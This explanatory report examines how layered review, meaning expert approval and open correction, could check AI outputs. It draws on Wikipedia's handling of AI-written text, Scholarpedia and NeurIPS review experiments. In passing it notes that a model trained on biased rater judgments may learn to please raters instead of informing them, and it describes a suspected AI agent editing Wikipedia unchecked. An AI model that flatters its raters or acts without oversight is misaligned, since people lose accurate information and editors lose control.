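# Combining expert review and open correction to check AI outputs

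## What is layered review, and why would AI outputs need it?

Layered review checks work in stages, with different people in charge of each stage. Scientific journals have long worked this way. An editor rejects the weakest submissions, two or three specialists read the rest and recommend changes, and after publication any reader who spots a mistake can request a correction. Each stage, or layer, has its own reviewers, powers and rule for reaching a verdict. A verdict is the recorded result of a review, such as "approved" at a journal, "reverted" on Wikipedia, "helpful" on a fact-checking note, or "preferred" when someone compares two chatbot answers.

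Most layers of review are either expert gatekeeping or open correction. Expert gatekeeping requires qualified people to approve work before it is published or used. Open correction lets many people flag, edit or rate the work, usually once it is public. Gatekeepers can stop an error before any reader sees it, but they are few and slow, and if they all tend to miss the same kind of error, no one else is there to catch it. Open correction draws on far more reviewers, but readers see errors before anyone has fixed them, and a page that nobody cares about may keep its errors for years. An institution that uses both hopes that people in one layer will notice what people in the other missed.

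Developers and researchers face the same choice with model outputs, meaning anything an AI model produces that someone may need to check, such as an answer, an article, a note or a piece of code. Huang and Siddarth (2023) warned in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* that mistakes in such outputs are often subtle, and that quality control would be hard without people dedicated to auditing. Models have improved greatly since then, but people still have to check the outputs.

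### What people do with verdicts on AI

The simplest use of a verdict is an audit, which measures how often a model is wrong. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. They took two answers to each question from a pool of eleven language models and split the answers into 1,913 claims. Three professional annotators then checked each claim against a preset list of web sources. They found support for 49% of the claims and contradiction for 13%. They could not settle another 29%, even though they nearly always had relevant pages, and the rest were opinions or other statements that are neither true nor false. Roughly one in five of the claims they could settle was therefore wrong. This is not the error rate of chatbots in general, because the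 questions came from topics on which people were already spreading falsehoods.

Expert review is also used to build tests of AI. For *GDPval*, a benchmark of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited people with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks based on their own jobs. Each task then went through layered review, with automated screening followed by at least three human reviews and revisions in between. Other experts in the same occupation ranked the finished work without knowing whether a person or a model had done it. Each comparison took over an hour on average, yet the graders agreed with one another 71% of the time, so even a careful verdict depends partly on which expert gives it.

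The third use is training. Raters score or rank things written by someone else, and records of which of two or more outputs they judged better are called preference data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method of that name, describes the classic procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model on examples of instructions and good responses. They then collect preference data and use it to train a reward model, a second model meant to predict what people will approve. Finally, they train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

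*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the reward model learns from pairs of candidate answers to the same request, and should give the higher score to the one the rater chose. In the last step, the developers add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with, so that the model does not produce strange outputs just because they score well. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) presents the reward model as a way to keep the reward tied to human preferences while asking people for fewer judgments. A limited number of human judgments can then steer a far larger number of outputs that no person ever reads.

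Verdicts can also reach a model less formally. Huang and Siddarth point out that the WebText dataset behind OpenAI's GPT models used scores from the discussion site Reddit to decide which text to include. People who voted on Reddit were helping to select training data, presumably without knowing it.

### More output than anyone can read

Suppose an expert works eight hours a day and takes three minutes to check each claim against its sources. The answers that Niwa and colleagues examined contained 11.3 claims on average, so the expert would need about 34 minutes per answer and could check 14 a day. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that by mid-2025 people were sending more than 2.5 billion messages a day to ChatGPT alone. If each message drew one answer, checking a single day's output would take nearly 180 million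 experts a full day.

Reading answers without checking them is much quicker, but it would still take too many people. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies and estimated that adults read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. Someone reading nonstop for eight hours would cover about 114,000 words, or some 285 answers of 400 words each. At that rate, reading the day's output would take almost 9 million people.

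These figures are rough, and today's volume is probably higher. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, whereas OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports more than 1 billion people using it. People also use it more as they get used to it, sending 50% more messages a day six months after signing up, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*. Money limits checking about as much as time does. Niwa and colleagues spent about $7.50 on each claim, or about $85 for an average answer.

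Reviewers can estimate how often a model makes serious errors without checking every answer. About 70 experts could check a random sample of 1,000 answers in a day. If a fifth of all answers contained a serious error, the estimate from that sample would be within about 2.5 percentage points of the true share, whether the model had produced a million answers or a billion. But checking a sample doesn't help people who received bad answers outside it, and it is a poor way to find rare failures. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 answers has about a 1% chance of appearing among the 1,000.

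In layered review, a cheap first layer could check all or many of the outputs and pass the doubtful cases to people whose time is expensive. The cheap layer might be a model. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) puts the cost of marking errors in 1,000 texts generated from data at about $500 with paid crowd workers and $3.60 with a language model. It also reports that several models mostly matched the level of agreement between two human annotators.

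The saving is real but does not carry over to every task. When the same researchers had models mark propaganda techniques in text, the best model scored 0.16 on a measure of agreement, compared with 0.31 for human annotators. Those models date from early 2025, and newer ones are much stronger. Niwa and colleagues found a more worrying weakness when they tested six models as fact-checkers in 2026. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the user's question than on supplementary detail. An automated first layer with that weakness would be least accurate on the claims that matter most to the user, and its average score would hide this.

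### The four templates

People were combining layers of review long before chatbots, and four online institutions are working examples. Wikipedia is the free encyclopedia that volunteers write and edit. Scholarpedia is a much smaller encyclopedia in which scholars write the articles and other scholars review them. Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites, the best known being Stack Overflow, for programmers. Community Notes lets users of the social network X add context to posts they consider misleading.

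A useful way to compare them comes from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage fisheries, forests and irrigation systems without a private owner or the state in charge. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies her design principles to AI. These include clear boundaries on who belongs, monitoring by people who answer to the community, and quick, inexpensive ways to resolve conflicts. Three of the columns below loosely follow those principles. Timing is not on Ostrom's list, but it matters a great deal for published text because it determines whether readers see an error.

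| Template | Who may act | Before or after publication | What settles a disagreement | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Almost anyone may edit most pages; administrators can protect pages and block accounts | After, on most pages | Discussion among editors, aiming at consensus | Past versions of each page and the editors' discussions |
| Scholarpedia | Experts write and review; readers may propose changes | Before | Reviewers must accept the article; afterwards its curator, the expert responsible for it, rules on changes | Named authors and curator, and the article's revision history |
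| Stack Exchange | Anyone may ask or answer on most sites; further powers come with reputation points | Mostly after | Votes rank answers; experienced users and elected moderators close or remove posts | Scores, edit histories and reasons for closure |
| Community Notes | Users who enrol as contributors write and rate notes | After the post appears, but before most users see the note | Bridging, a form of scoring that rewards approval from people who usually disagree | Public files of notes and ratings, and the scoring code |

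Scholarpedia is the closest to pure expert gatekeeping, and Wikipedia is the closest to pure open correction. Community Notes has features of both. A post is public before any note corrects it, but the note needs approval before it is shown to everyone, and the people who approve it need no qualifications.

Much of Wikipedia's reviewing also leaves no explicit verdict. An edit stands because nobody has reverted it. On a busy page, that is decent evidence that the edit is sound, since many people who knew the subject had the chance to object.

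### How a model output differs from an encyclopedia article

When only one person reads an answer, a lack of objections is much weaker evidence that it is correct, and most model outputs are private. Even the researchers who study ChatGPT do not read people's chats. To protect privacy, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used an automated pipeline to sort the conversations in *How People Use ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that the analysis covered 1.5 million conversations. The person who sees the answer often asked because they did not know it, so they are a weak judge of whether it is correct.

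Users also do not reliably report what displeases them. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 1,058 people to write down privately what they were thinking while they talked to a chatbot. One of them wanted help preparing for a conference trip and found the chatbot's checklist generic, but replied by asking for a structured breakdown without mentioning the problem. In a log of the conversation, a disappointed user who asks for more in this way would look much like a satisfied one. This may partly explain why only 2.9% of user messages in the dataset were retries or revisions of an earlier request, which Jin and colleagues take as a sign that people rarely need to try again.

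The methods of Wikipedia and Community Notes are the hardest to apply to private AI outputs, because both depend on many people looking at the same thing. Bridging also needs ratings from people of different outlooks on the same note. Stack Exchange's voting has the same problem. Scholarpedia's method is easier to apply, because two reviewers bound to confidentiality could in principle examine a private output. An auditor can also avoid the privacy problem by questioning the model directly, as Niwa and colleagues did, and showing the answers to anyone, though those questions may not resemble what people ask in private. Some outputs do become public, such as an AI-written encyclopedia article or code in a shared project, and the existing methods need far less adaptation for those.

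A typical chatbot answer is also read only once, whereas an encyclopedia article is read for years. When an editor corrects a date on Wikipedia, everyone who opens the page afterwards benefits. Correcting a chatbot's answer after the user has closed the window helps nobody directly, and the next person to ask may get a differently worded answer with a different mistake. Slow open correction therefore loses most of its value. Expert gatekeeping is even harder to justify because it takes so much of the expert's time. A scholar can justify spending a week on an article that students will consult for ten years, but hardly on an answer that one person will skim.

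This calculation changes because developers can retrain the model on the expert's verdict, whereas a human author may or may not learn from a reviewer's comments. *Deep Learning for Physicists* describes a loop in which developers collect new judgments on the model's latest outputs, refine the reward model and train again, improving both the answers and the reward. An hour of expert review can then affect future answers to similar questions. Slow, costly review like Scholarpedia's starts to make economic sense again, provided that what the model learns from the outputs the expert saw carries over to those nobody will see.

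Bad verdicts can also affect a model through training. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) cites earlier research in which an assertive tone skewed how many factual errors people perceived in an answer. A model trained on such judgments may learn to please its raters instead of informing them. Templates that turn many quick votes into a score, as Stack Exchange does, are the most exposed to this problem. The Wikipedia template also loses its easy undo when applied to model training. A Wikipedia editor can reverse a bad change in seconds because the page's history records exactly what changed and when, but a developer can rarely trace a model's bad habit to the verdicts that caused it. Removing the habit usually requires more training, with more verdicts.

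## How does Wikipedia catch errors, and how has it coped with AI-written text?

Wikipedia mostly publishes first and reviews afterwards. People edit the English edition about 142,000 times a day, and their edits go live at once (Halfaker and Geiger, 2020, *ORES*). That is far fewer than the 2.5 billion messages a day that people were sending to ChatGPT. In 2019 the English edition had about 66,000 active editors a month, so each would have had only about two edits a day to check if they had shared the work equally.

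### One bad edit, layer by layer

Suppose someone without an account changes a small-town bridge's opening year from 1931 to 1913 without giving a source. When that person presses publish, Wikipedia first checks the edit against edit filters, which are rules volunteers have written to detect known patterns of abuse, such as deleting most of a page or typing a string of obscenities. A filter can block the edit, warn the person or attach a tag for later reviewers. Swapping two digits doesn't fit any of these patterns, so the new date goes live.

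The next layer is ClueBot NG, a program that volunteers run to revert obvious vandalism, usually within seconds. Its operators set it to act only when it rates an edit as very likely to be vandalism, because wrongly reverting a good edit can put off an honest newcomer. It would probably leave the bridge edit alone, since many honest corrections also change only a year.

Other programs score edits and leave the decision to people. The best documented is ORES, which the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia's servers, launched in 2015. By 2020 it offered 110 models covering 44 languages. One kind of model estimates whether an edit is damaging, and another estimates whether the person meant well. Using both helps editors stop vandals while giving advice to well-meaning newcomers, who can do the same damage. The foundation has since replaced ORES with a service called Lift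 Wing, whose newer models estimate how likely editors are to revert an edit.

Patrollers, the volunteers who watch the feed of recent changes, use these scores to decide what to look at first. One of them might notice that an unregistered user has changed a date without citing a source, and undo the edit with a click. Halfaker and Geiger write that the models and patrollers together remove most damaging edits within seconds. This slightly overstates the system's performance, because researchers can only time the errors that somebody found.

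If the patrollers miss the wrong year in the bridge article, an editor with the page on their watchlist may still catch it. Any registered editor can keep a list of pages and see each change to them. The person who wrote the article may well be watching it, and is also the most likely to know the right date. If nobody is watching the page, the wrong year may stay for a very long time.

Suppose the author restores 1931 and the newcomer changes it back. The two are supposed to stop reverting each other and discuss the date on the article's talk page, where an editor usually wins by producing a reliable source. If they cannot agree, they can invite other editors. Administrators, experienced volunteers whom the community has trusted with extra powers, step in when someone keeps reverting. They can block an account or lock a page, but they have no special say in deciding when the bridge opened.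 They also deal with sockpuppets, extra accounts that one person uses to pretend to be several people. The title of Techdirt's *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia’s Volunteers* (2026) suggests how heavy the workload is.

When Wikipedia's popularity grew rapidly between 2005 and 2007, editors turned to prediction models and standard warning messages to keep up. Halfaker and Geiger cite research that attributes a steady decline in the number of editors to the unfriendly reception this gave newcomers. For *Keeping Community in the Loop* (2020), Smith, Yu and colleagues interviewed 16 people with a stake in ORES, including its main developer, who was also a co-author of the paper. The interviewees wanted software to reduce the work of maintaining the encyclopedia, but they also wanted people to keep the final say and newcomers to have a better experience. These goals conflict,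 because software saves less work when a person must confirm its every decision.

### New pages, and edits that wait for approval

New articles get a separate review because they have no earlier version to restore and hardly anyone is watching them. On the English Wikipedia, people with new accounts normally cannot publish an article directly. They submit a draft, which a volunteer accepts or declines. Other volunteers, called new-page reviewers, check articles published by more established users to see whether the subject deserves an article, whether the text is copied, and whether it has sources. Search engines generally do not list a new article until a reviewer has approved it or 90 days have passed. If an editor proposes deleting an article, the community typically discusses it for seven days, though administrators can delete the clearest cases immediately.

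Wikipedia can also hold back edits to existing pages. On the English edition, administrators can place a troubled page under "pending changes", so that most readers see the last approved version until a reviewer accepts edits by new or unregistered users. Some other editions do this on a much larger scale with software called FlaggedRevs, which publishes trusted users' edits immediately and holds everyone else's in a queue. On German Wikipedia, editors become trusted automatically after at least 300 edits, 30 of them with comments.

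This gives a rare chance to see what happens when an open institution starts reviewing contributions before publishing them. In *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022) studied 17 language editions, from German and Russian to Interlingua, that had switched on FlaggedRevs. They compared monthly figures for the 12 months before the switch with the 12 months after, looking for a sudden jump or a change in trend. Because some editions are much bigger than others, they measured each edition's changes against its own normal month-to-month variation, in standard deviations. They also separated returning editors, most of whose edits still appeared immediately, from people without accounts and people making their first edit with an account, whose edits now had to wait for review.

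The number of bad edits that readers could see, meaning edits that someone later reverted, fell by about 1.8 standard deviations in each of the two groups whose edits had to wait for review, and by about 1.3 across all editors. This is partly true by definition, because an edit that a reviewer rejects never becomes visible. But it does show that reviewers were stopping bad edits in the queue.

Tran and colleagues found little evidence that the system drove people away, as critics of such systems expect, or made them more careful, as supporters hope. The share of edits that were reverted did not clearly change in any group, so the system hid bad edits without improving what people submitted. First-time editors with accounts contributed about as much as before. People without accounts made fewer edits, by about 0.6 standard deviations, though the paper is inconsistent about whether this drop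 remains statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. New editors were also slightly less likely to return, with the return rate falling by about 2% among registered newcomers whose first edits never went live.

The study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more in the monthly figures, so it might have missed a modest loss of good contributions. It also judged edits by whether they were reverted, so if a reviewer let the wrong bridge date through and nobody noticed, that would count as a good edit. This could easily happen, because FlaggedRevs reviewers look for vandalism and obvious mistakes and do not check every fact.

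The review system also needs many reviewers. German Wikipedia had 19,994 users with review rights, and the median wait for review of an edit by someone without an account was two hours. Russian Wikipedia had 2,422, and the median wait was more than 13 days. The Wikimedia Foundation stopped accepting new editions into the system in April 2017 because the system had technical problems and took up staff time.

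### What AI-written text gets past

Wikipedia's layers of checking are good at spotting text that looks wrong, but AI-written text usually looks fine. Sage Ross, chief technology officer of Wiki Education, a non-profit that teaches students and academics to edit Wikipedia, made this point at a panel in September 2026. Editors used to judge how far to trust a stranger by whether the writing was coherent and showed some familiarity with the subject. AI "really breaks down those signals", Ross said, according to Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026).

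In 2023 a few volunteers started WikiProject AI Cleanup to find AI-written text and repair or remove it. Ellia Lebleu, one of the founders, told NPR that they had begun to notice articles in a style unlike Wikipedia's (WUSF, *Wikipedia editors publish new guide to help readers detect entries*, 2025). They produced similar prose with ChatGPT to study its patterns, and collected phrases that recurred, which helped them find more (404 Media, *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*). The project now publishes a field guide, *Signs of AI writing*, which warns that people also write this way, since the models learned from human writing, including Wikipedia.

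It is difficult to measure how much of Wikipedia is AI-written. In 2024, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, ran two automated detectors on recently created pages. The detectors, set to wrongly flag about 1% of articles from before the release of GPT-3.5, flagged over 5% of new English articles. If the error rate was the same on new articles, about a fifth of those flags would have been false. The Signpost (2024), a newspaper produced by Wikipedia's volunteers, welcomed the study as concrete evidence but raised serious concerns about the reliability of its numbers.

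People also misjudge whether text is AI-generated. The project's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* cites research in which heavy users of language models could tell whether an article was AI-generated about 90% of the time. If 100 of 1,000 new articles come from AI, a reviewer who judges both kinds correctly 90% of the time will flag 90 of the AI articles and 90 of the 900 that people wrote, so half of the accusations will be false. In the discussion thread *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, someone who has edited for 16 years describes being wrongly accused of adding AI text to an article they had mostly written themselves, and calls the search for a remedy "bruising". This is one side's account of a dispute that was still going on, but the calculation above suggests that we should expect such cases.

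English Wikipedia therefore requires more than suspicion before it deletes a page. Under a rule called G15, administrators may delete an AI-generated page without the usual discussion. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, explains the rule in detail. The page must show clear marks of unreviewed machine output, such as a chatbot's reply to the user left in the text or references that do not exist. Reviewers must first rule out innocent explanations like a typing error or a dead link. Neither a single faulty citation nor a high detector score is enough. The page's creator can object, and can ask for another review after the deletion.

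### Real sources that do not support the text

G15 is aimed at crude failures, but Wiki Education found that a subtler failure was far more common. Its programs bring in about 19% of all new active editors on the English edition, so its staff had a large body of newcomers' work to examine. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that they ran 3,078 new articles from those programs, going back to 2022, through a detector called Pangram. It flagged 178, or just under 6%. None of the flagged articles dated from before ChatGPT's launch, and the share flagged rose from term to term. About half of the staff then spent a month of summer 2025 checking the flagged articles by hand.

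They expected to find invented sources, but only 7% of the flagged articles had any, which would be about 12 articles. More than two-thirds failed verification, meaning that they cited real sources for claims those sources did not contain. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every sentence with a citation had this fault. The claims might still have been true, but readers could not confirm them by checking the cited sources.

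A reviewer can spot an invented source within a minute, because the link is dead or a search for the title finds nothing. It is harder to catch a real source that doesn't support the claim, because the link opens, the title matches the subject, and the claim sounds like something the source could contain. The reviewer has to get the full text, which may be a book or behind a paywall, and read enough of it to be sure that the claim is missing. At three minutes a claim, checking an article with 40 cited sentences would take two hours. Wiki Education reports that most of the edits its staff ended up reverting had looked acceptable at first.

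Errors can also be harder to catch when the cited sources are in another language. 林 describes a case from WikiProject AI Cleanup in which AI-written passages in an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* cited German and French sources. The sources existed, but they were off topic, and the French one was about a different species. An English-speaking patroller would have had little reason to doubt the references because they looked respectable.

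The earlier layers offer little help here. Edit filters and ClueBot NG look for signs of abuse, which careful-sounding, footnoted prose does not show. Patrollers have seconds for each edit, and few people watch a new article. These layers can all pass the same false citation because nobody has opened the source, so adding more quick reviewers would not help much.

Wiki Education's finding is limited because its staff checked only the articles Pangram had flagged. There is no matching figure for articles that students wrote themselves, and human editors also cite sources that do not support their claims. The articles date from 2022 to 2025, and the students used whatever chatbot they had, which was often not the best available. But the problem remained a year later. At the September 2026 panel, Ross said that the models of the day could get facts right and point to suitable sources, but AI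 "usually completely breaks down" when matching each claim to its source. Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, had found some failure of verification in every flagged text he examined.

Warning editors early seems to have worked better than fixing their text later. In the second half of 2025, Wiki Education checked participants' edits almost immediately and sent automated emails to anyone whose text looked AI-generated. Of the 1,406 alerts, 78% concerned practice pages and other work outside live articles, where an error did little harm. Only 5% of the 6,357 new editors that autumn triggered an alert on a live article. Staff had expected about 25% based on the earlier trend, but without a comparison group it is hard to know how much of the difference was due to the emails. The detector made mistakes on bibliographies and outlines, and staff turned off the emails for those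 exercises.

English Wikipedia now has a simpler version of this for everyone. 林 reports that since 24 September 2026, the site's visual editor has by default warned people who paste in longer passages from chatbots including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. If they keep the text, the editor prompts them for a reason. It detects chatbot text from origin information included in the paste, so it catches only some cases, and it cannot check whether the sources support the claims.

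Even a careful check of the source can fail if AI wrote the source. The French technology news site Next has identified roughly 20,000 French-language news sites as largely AI-generated. LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that more than 30,000 references and footnotes on Wikipedia lead to 2,187 of them. A reviewer may open one of these pages, find the claim there and approve it. To catch the problem, the reviewer would also have to ask where the page got its facts.

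### The ban, and the argument over it

English Wikipedia first adopted a guideline, dated 24 November 2025, that editors should not use language models to write new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025). Many editors saw it as a placeholder because it did not cover AI text added to existing articles. On 20 March 2026, editors replaced it with a much broader guideline. They may no longer use language models "to generate or rewrite article content" (quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*), with two exceptions.

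Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, provided that they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to help translate articles from other language editions, which has separate rules but also requires a person to check the result. The guideline, as quoted in Slashdot's *Wikipedia Bans Use of Generative AI* (2026), requires checking copy-edits because models "can go beyond what you ask of them" and change the meaning so that the sources no longer support the text.

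The translation exception is the riskier of the two, because a translator may reasonably assume that the original article's citations are sound. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes the Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit that pays translators and uses language models to automate most of the job. Editors noticed that some of the translations introduced errors. One draft, about the French La Bourdonnaye family, cited a page of a book for the family's origins. Lebleu found the error by looking up the page, the same slow check that Wiki Education's staff had to make.

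Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports overwhelming support for the March guideline in a discussion involving more than 40 editors. An exact tally would mean less than in an election, because some participants comment without taking a side, and the volunteer who closes the discussion is supposed to weigh the arguments as well as count the people on each side. In practice, Wikipedia's consensus is formed only by the editors who take part, and 40 people are roughly one in 1,650 of the edition's monthly active editors, going by the 2019 figure.

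The best argument for the ban is that a chatbot can write an article in a minute that takes a volunteer hours to verify. Wiki Education's staff concluded that they spent far longer checking AI-written articles than they would have spent researching and writing them. Before the ban, reports to administrators increasingly concerned language models, and editors were "being overwhelmed", according to a remark quoted by 404 Media. AI agents that edit on their own make the imbalance worse. In early March a suspected agent called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles and edited other pages. Lebleu, who proposed the guideline, told Adair that such an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day". The ban lets editors remove plainly machine-written text without first disproving it line by line.

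Some supporters also care about who writes the encyclopedia. IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) describes the aim as protecting a "purely human-written corpus". This would also matter to AI developers, because they train models on Wikipedia. Others distrust the technology. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, told the news agency AFP in June 2026 that newer models make things up less often but that the problem was still "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*).

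The opposing case is that editors should judge the text and ignore how it was produced. Wikipedia has always let strangers contribute and relied on others to fix their mistakes, and an accurate paragraph with sound citations serves readers equally well whether a person or an AI drafted it. AI systems can sometimes write such paragraphs. Bayer (2024) discusses a preprint from FutureHouse, a non-profit building AI for science, on PaperQA2, a system that searches research papers and writes cited summaries in the style of Wikipedia. Its developers found the summaries significantly more accurate than existing human-written articles. Models have become much stronger since. Banning all generated text excludes good contributions along with bad ones and gives people who use AI carefully a reason to hide it.

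Wiki Education came close to testing the opposing view, that AI text can be reviewed like any other text. It allowed flagged text back into Wikipedia if the course instructor, as an expert on the subject, could confirm that it was accurate and find each fact in its cited source. Many instructors who tried could not. This kind of review does catch the errors, but someone has to spend hours on it, and the text is often deleted anyway. PaperQA2 does not remove this difficulty, because a reviewer cannot easily tell whether a new article came from a careful research system or from a student's single request to a chatbot.

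The ban therefore makes sense for now because volunteers' time is limited, and the case for it would weaken if citations became quick to check. One volunteer has already built an AI tool that compares claims with their cited sources. Lebleu told IEEE Spectrum in October 2026 that the tool still makes mistakes, according to 林. An auditor of model outputs needs such a tool even more than Wikipedia does, because all the text under review comes from a model and so can't be banned. People would still have to check a sample of claims against the sources themselves, including claims the tool had passed, to find out how often it was wrong.

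## What does expert approval before publication catch, and what does it cost?

Scholarpedia has specialists check claims before readers see them, whereas Wikipedia's volunteers usually check them afterward, often without knowing the subject well. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich launched Scholarpedia in February 2006, using the same software as Wikipedia. He was impressed by how many good articles Wikipedia's volunteers had produced, but thought they could not catch damage that only a specialist would notice. His patent application for the system, *Method of Peer Review of a Web-Based Encyclopedia* (Izhikevich, 2007), gives the example of a prankster who changes a plus sign to a minus sign in an equation.

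### How an article gets in

In Scholarpedia's early years, Izhikevich invited authors himself or the public elected them. Since October 2011 anyone has been able to propose an article, but they need a sponsor before anyone reviews a finished text. The sponsor must be a curator, meaning an expert already responsible for a published article. According to Scholarpedia's *Frequently Asked Questions*, sponsors vouch that the topic is within their own expertise, that at least one author is an established expert, and that the encyclopedia does not already cover the subject.

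The authors then write the article, and they or the editors invite reviewers. Scholarpedia accepts the article only if two curators approve it and no editor or invited reviewer rejects it. Once the authors approve the final version, Scholarpedia publishes it with a permanent identifier so that other scholars can cite it like a journal paper. The authors choose the most established expert among them as the article's curator.

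Scholarpedia makes approvals public and keeps rejections anonymous, so reviewers risk their reputations if they approve a bad article but can reject one without fear of an angry colleague. However, reviewers can read an article before agreeing to review it, and Scholarpedia expects some who think it is poor to decline politely. Two public approvals could therefore follow several refusals that nobody recorded. Anyone copying this system to check model outputs should also record who declined and why.

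### What the curator does, and what happens when the curator stops

Any registered user can edit a published article, but readers keep seeing the last approved version until someone approves the new one. Readers can look up the pending version, which carries a warning that it may contain mistakes. In Izhikevich's design, the curator also grades each edit on a scale from "mostly wrong" to "major contribution", and each contributor's grades add up to a score.

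If the curator stops responding for a set period, Scholarpedia is supposed to offer the job to the person with the highest score on that article, or to someone the curator has named. The rule is sensible, but the scores come from curators. If a curator never graded anyone's edits, nobody has a score on that article, and Scholarpedia would have to look for someone who had earned a high score elsewhere.

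Scholarpedia later made it easier to approve edits without the curator. Anyone who has written, sponsored, reviewed or successfully edited an article becomes a contributor to it, and two contributors who agree can approve an edit. The curator still has the final say. Contributors earn credit when their votes match the final decision, and those who are wrong more often than right lose their vote. Scholarpedia calls this "What Would Curator Do?" It keeps the curator's standards in force while the curator is busy, but it also gives contributors a reason to vote for what the curator would accept even if the curator is mistaken, a weakness that reward models share.

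If nobody responds to an edit, Scholarpedia suggests writing to the article's sponsor or one of its reviewers. beSpacific's *Scholarpedia* also describes a procedure for electing a new curator when the old one resigns or cannot serve. Both remedies work only if somebody notices the problem and cares enough to act.

### A good start, then almost nothing

Scholarpedia's authors included John Hopfield, who wrote on Hopfield networks, and Geoffrey Hinton, who wrote on the Boltzmann machine, which he helped invent (dblp, *Scholarpedia, Volume 2*). Few people could have explained these subjects better. But inventors also have a stake in how an encyclopedia presents their inventions, and reviewers from the same small field may not notice what an outsider would question.

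The same listing has 188 articles for 2007, and dblp's *Scholarpedia, Volume 3* has 219 for 2008, but dblp's *Scholarpedia, Volume 15* has four for all of 2020. Scholarpedia published seven in 2024, and dblp's *Scholarpedia, Volume 20* lists two for the first eight months of 2025. Scholarpedia had 1,816 peer-reviewed articles in December 2022, when the English Wikipedia had about 6.6 million. At the recent pace, it would still have fewer than 1,850 today.

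The comparison of totals is a little unfair, since Scholarpedia was never meant to cover villages and footballers. Its decline is more telling. Eight months after the launch, the Institute for the Future of the Book's *scholarpedia* also reported that the public had hardly revised the articles experts had approved, an early sign that readers would do little to improve them.

### Why expert encyclopedias stall

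People have offered several explanations for why such projects struggle, including slow review, too few experts, weak incentives and competition from Wikipedia. The histories of four encyclopedias allow a rough test of them.

Jimmy Wales founded Nupedia in March 2000, with Larry Sanger as editor-in-chief. Each article had to pass seven review steps before publication, and Nupedia produced 21 articles in its first year. In January 2001 Wales and Sanger started Wikipedia, which had no approval step and was meant to supply Nupedia with drafts. Wikipedia had about 20,000 articles by the end of that year, and Nupedia closed in September 2003. Slow review looks like a large part of the cause of Nupedia's slow start. Competition from Wikipedia cannot explain it, because Wikipedia did not exist for most of Nupedia's first year. Izhikevich blamed a lack of participants, but a seven-step review is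 likely to drive participants away.

Expert review explains Scholarpedia's decline less well. Scholarpedia also used expert review, yet in 2008 it published ten times as many articles as Nupedia had in its first year. Competition from the English Wikipedia, which already had more than two million articles by then, had not prevented this good start either.

Many experts already write overviews of their subjects. Scholarpedia estimates that scholars published more than 80,000 review articles in 2012, usually after months of exchanges with editors. They evidently had the time and patience, but they wrote for journals. To attract them, Scholarpedia offered the same kind of credit, with named authors, formal citations and peer review that they could mention on a CV. This may have helped at first, but the credit comes mostly at publication. A curator who spends an evening on a stranger's correction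 six years later gets very little credit for it.

Sanger tried a different arrangement with Citizendium, which had just launched when Open Access News' *Scholarpedia* (2006) compared the two projects. He planned to start from a copy of Wikipedia and add expert oversight. Citizendium gathered thousands of articles, but its experts formally approved fewer than 200 of them, and most contributors gradually left. Competition is a better explanation here, because someone who enjoyed writing for an open encyclopedia could reach far more readers on Wikipedia, without an expert supervising them.

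The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is the exception. Experts write and maintain its entries, and other experts review them before publication, yet it has kept going since 1995 and had 1,774 entries by August 2022. A university supports it, whereas Scholarpedia's budget covers little more than servers and basic maintenance. Four projects are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that expert approval can sustain an encyclopedia, though only a small one, if somebody has the job of recruiting experts and reminding them to respond.

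### Two committees, the same papers

Researchers have hardly studied Scholarpedia's accuracy, so the best evidence on expert approval comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference whose organizers have twice had separate groups of experts judge the same papers. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 review, sent about 170 of that year's 1,678 submissions to two committees. They revisit the experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger version from the 2021 conference.

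They chose a tenth of the 2021 submissions at random and made a second copy of each. Each copy had its own reviewers, normally at least three, and its own area chair, a senior researcher who leads the discussion and recommends a decision. The committees did not know that the papers had been copied. When the authors received their first comments, 882 of the papers were still under review.

The committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of the 882 papers, or 23%. On average, each committee accepted 22.7% of the papers. If both had accepted papers at random at that rate, they would have disagreed about 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, of them. The experts' rate of disagreement was therefore only about a third lower than the rate expected by chance.

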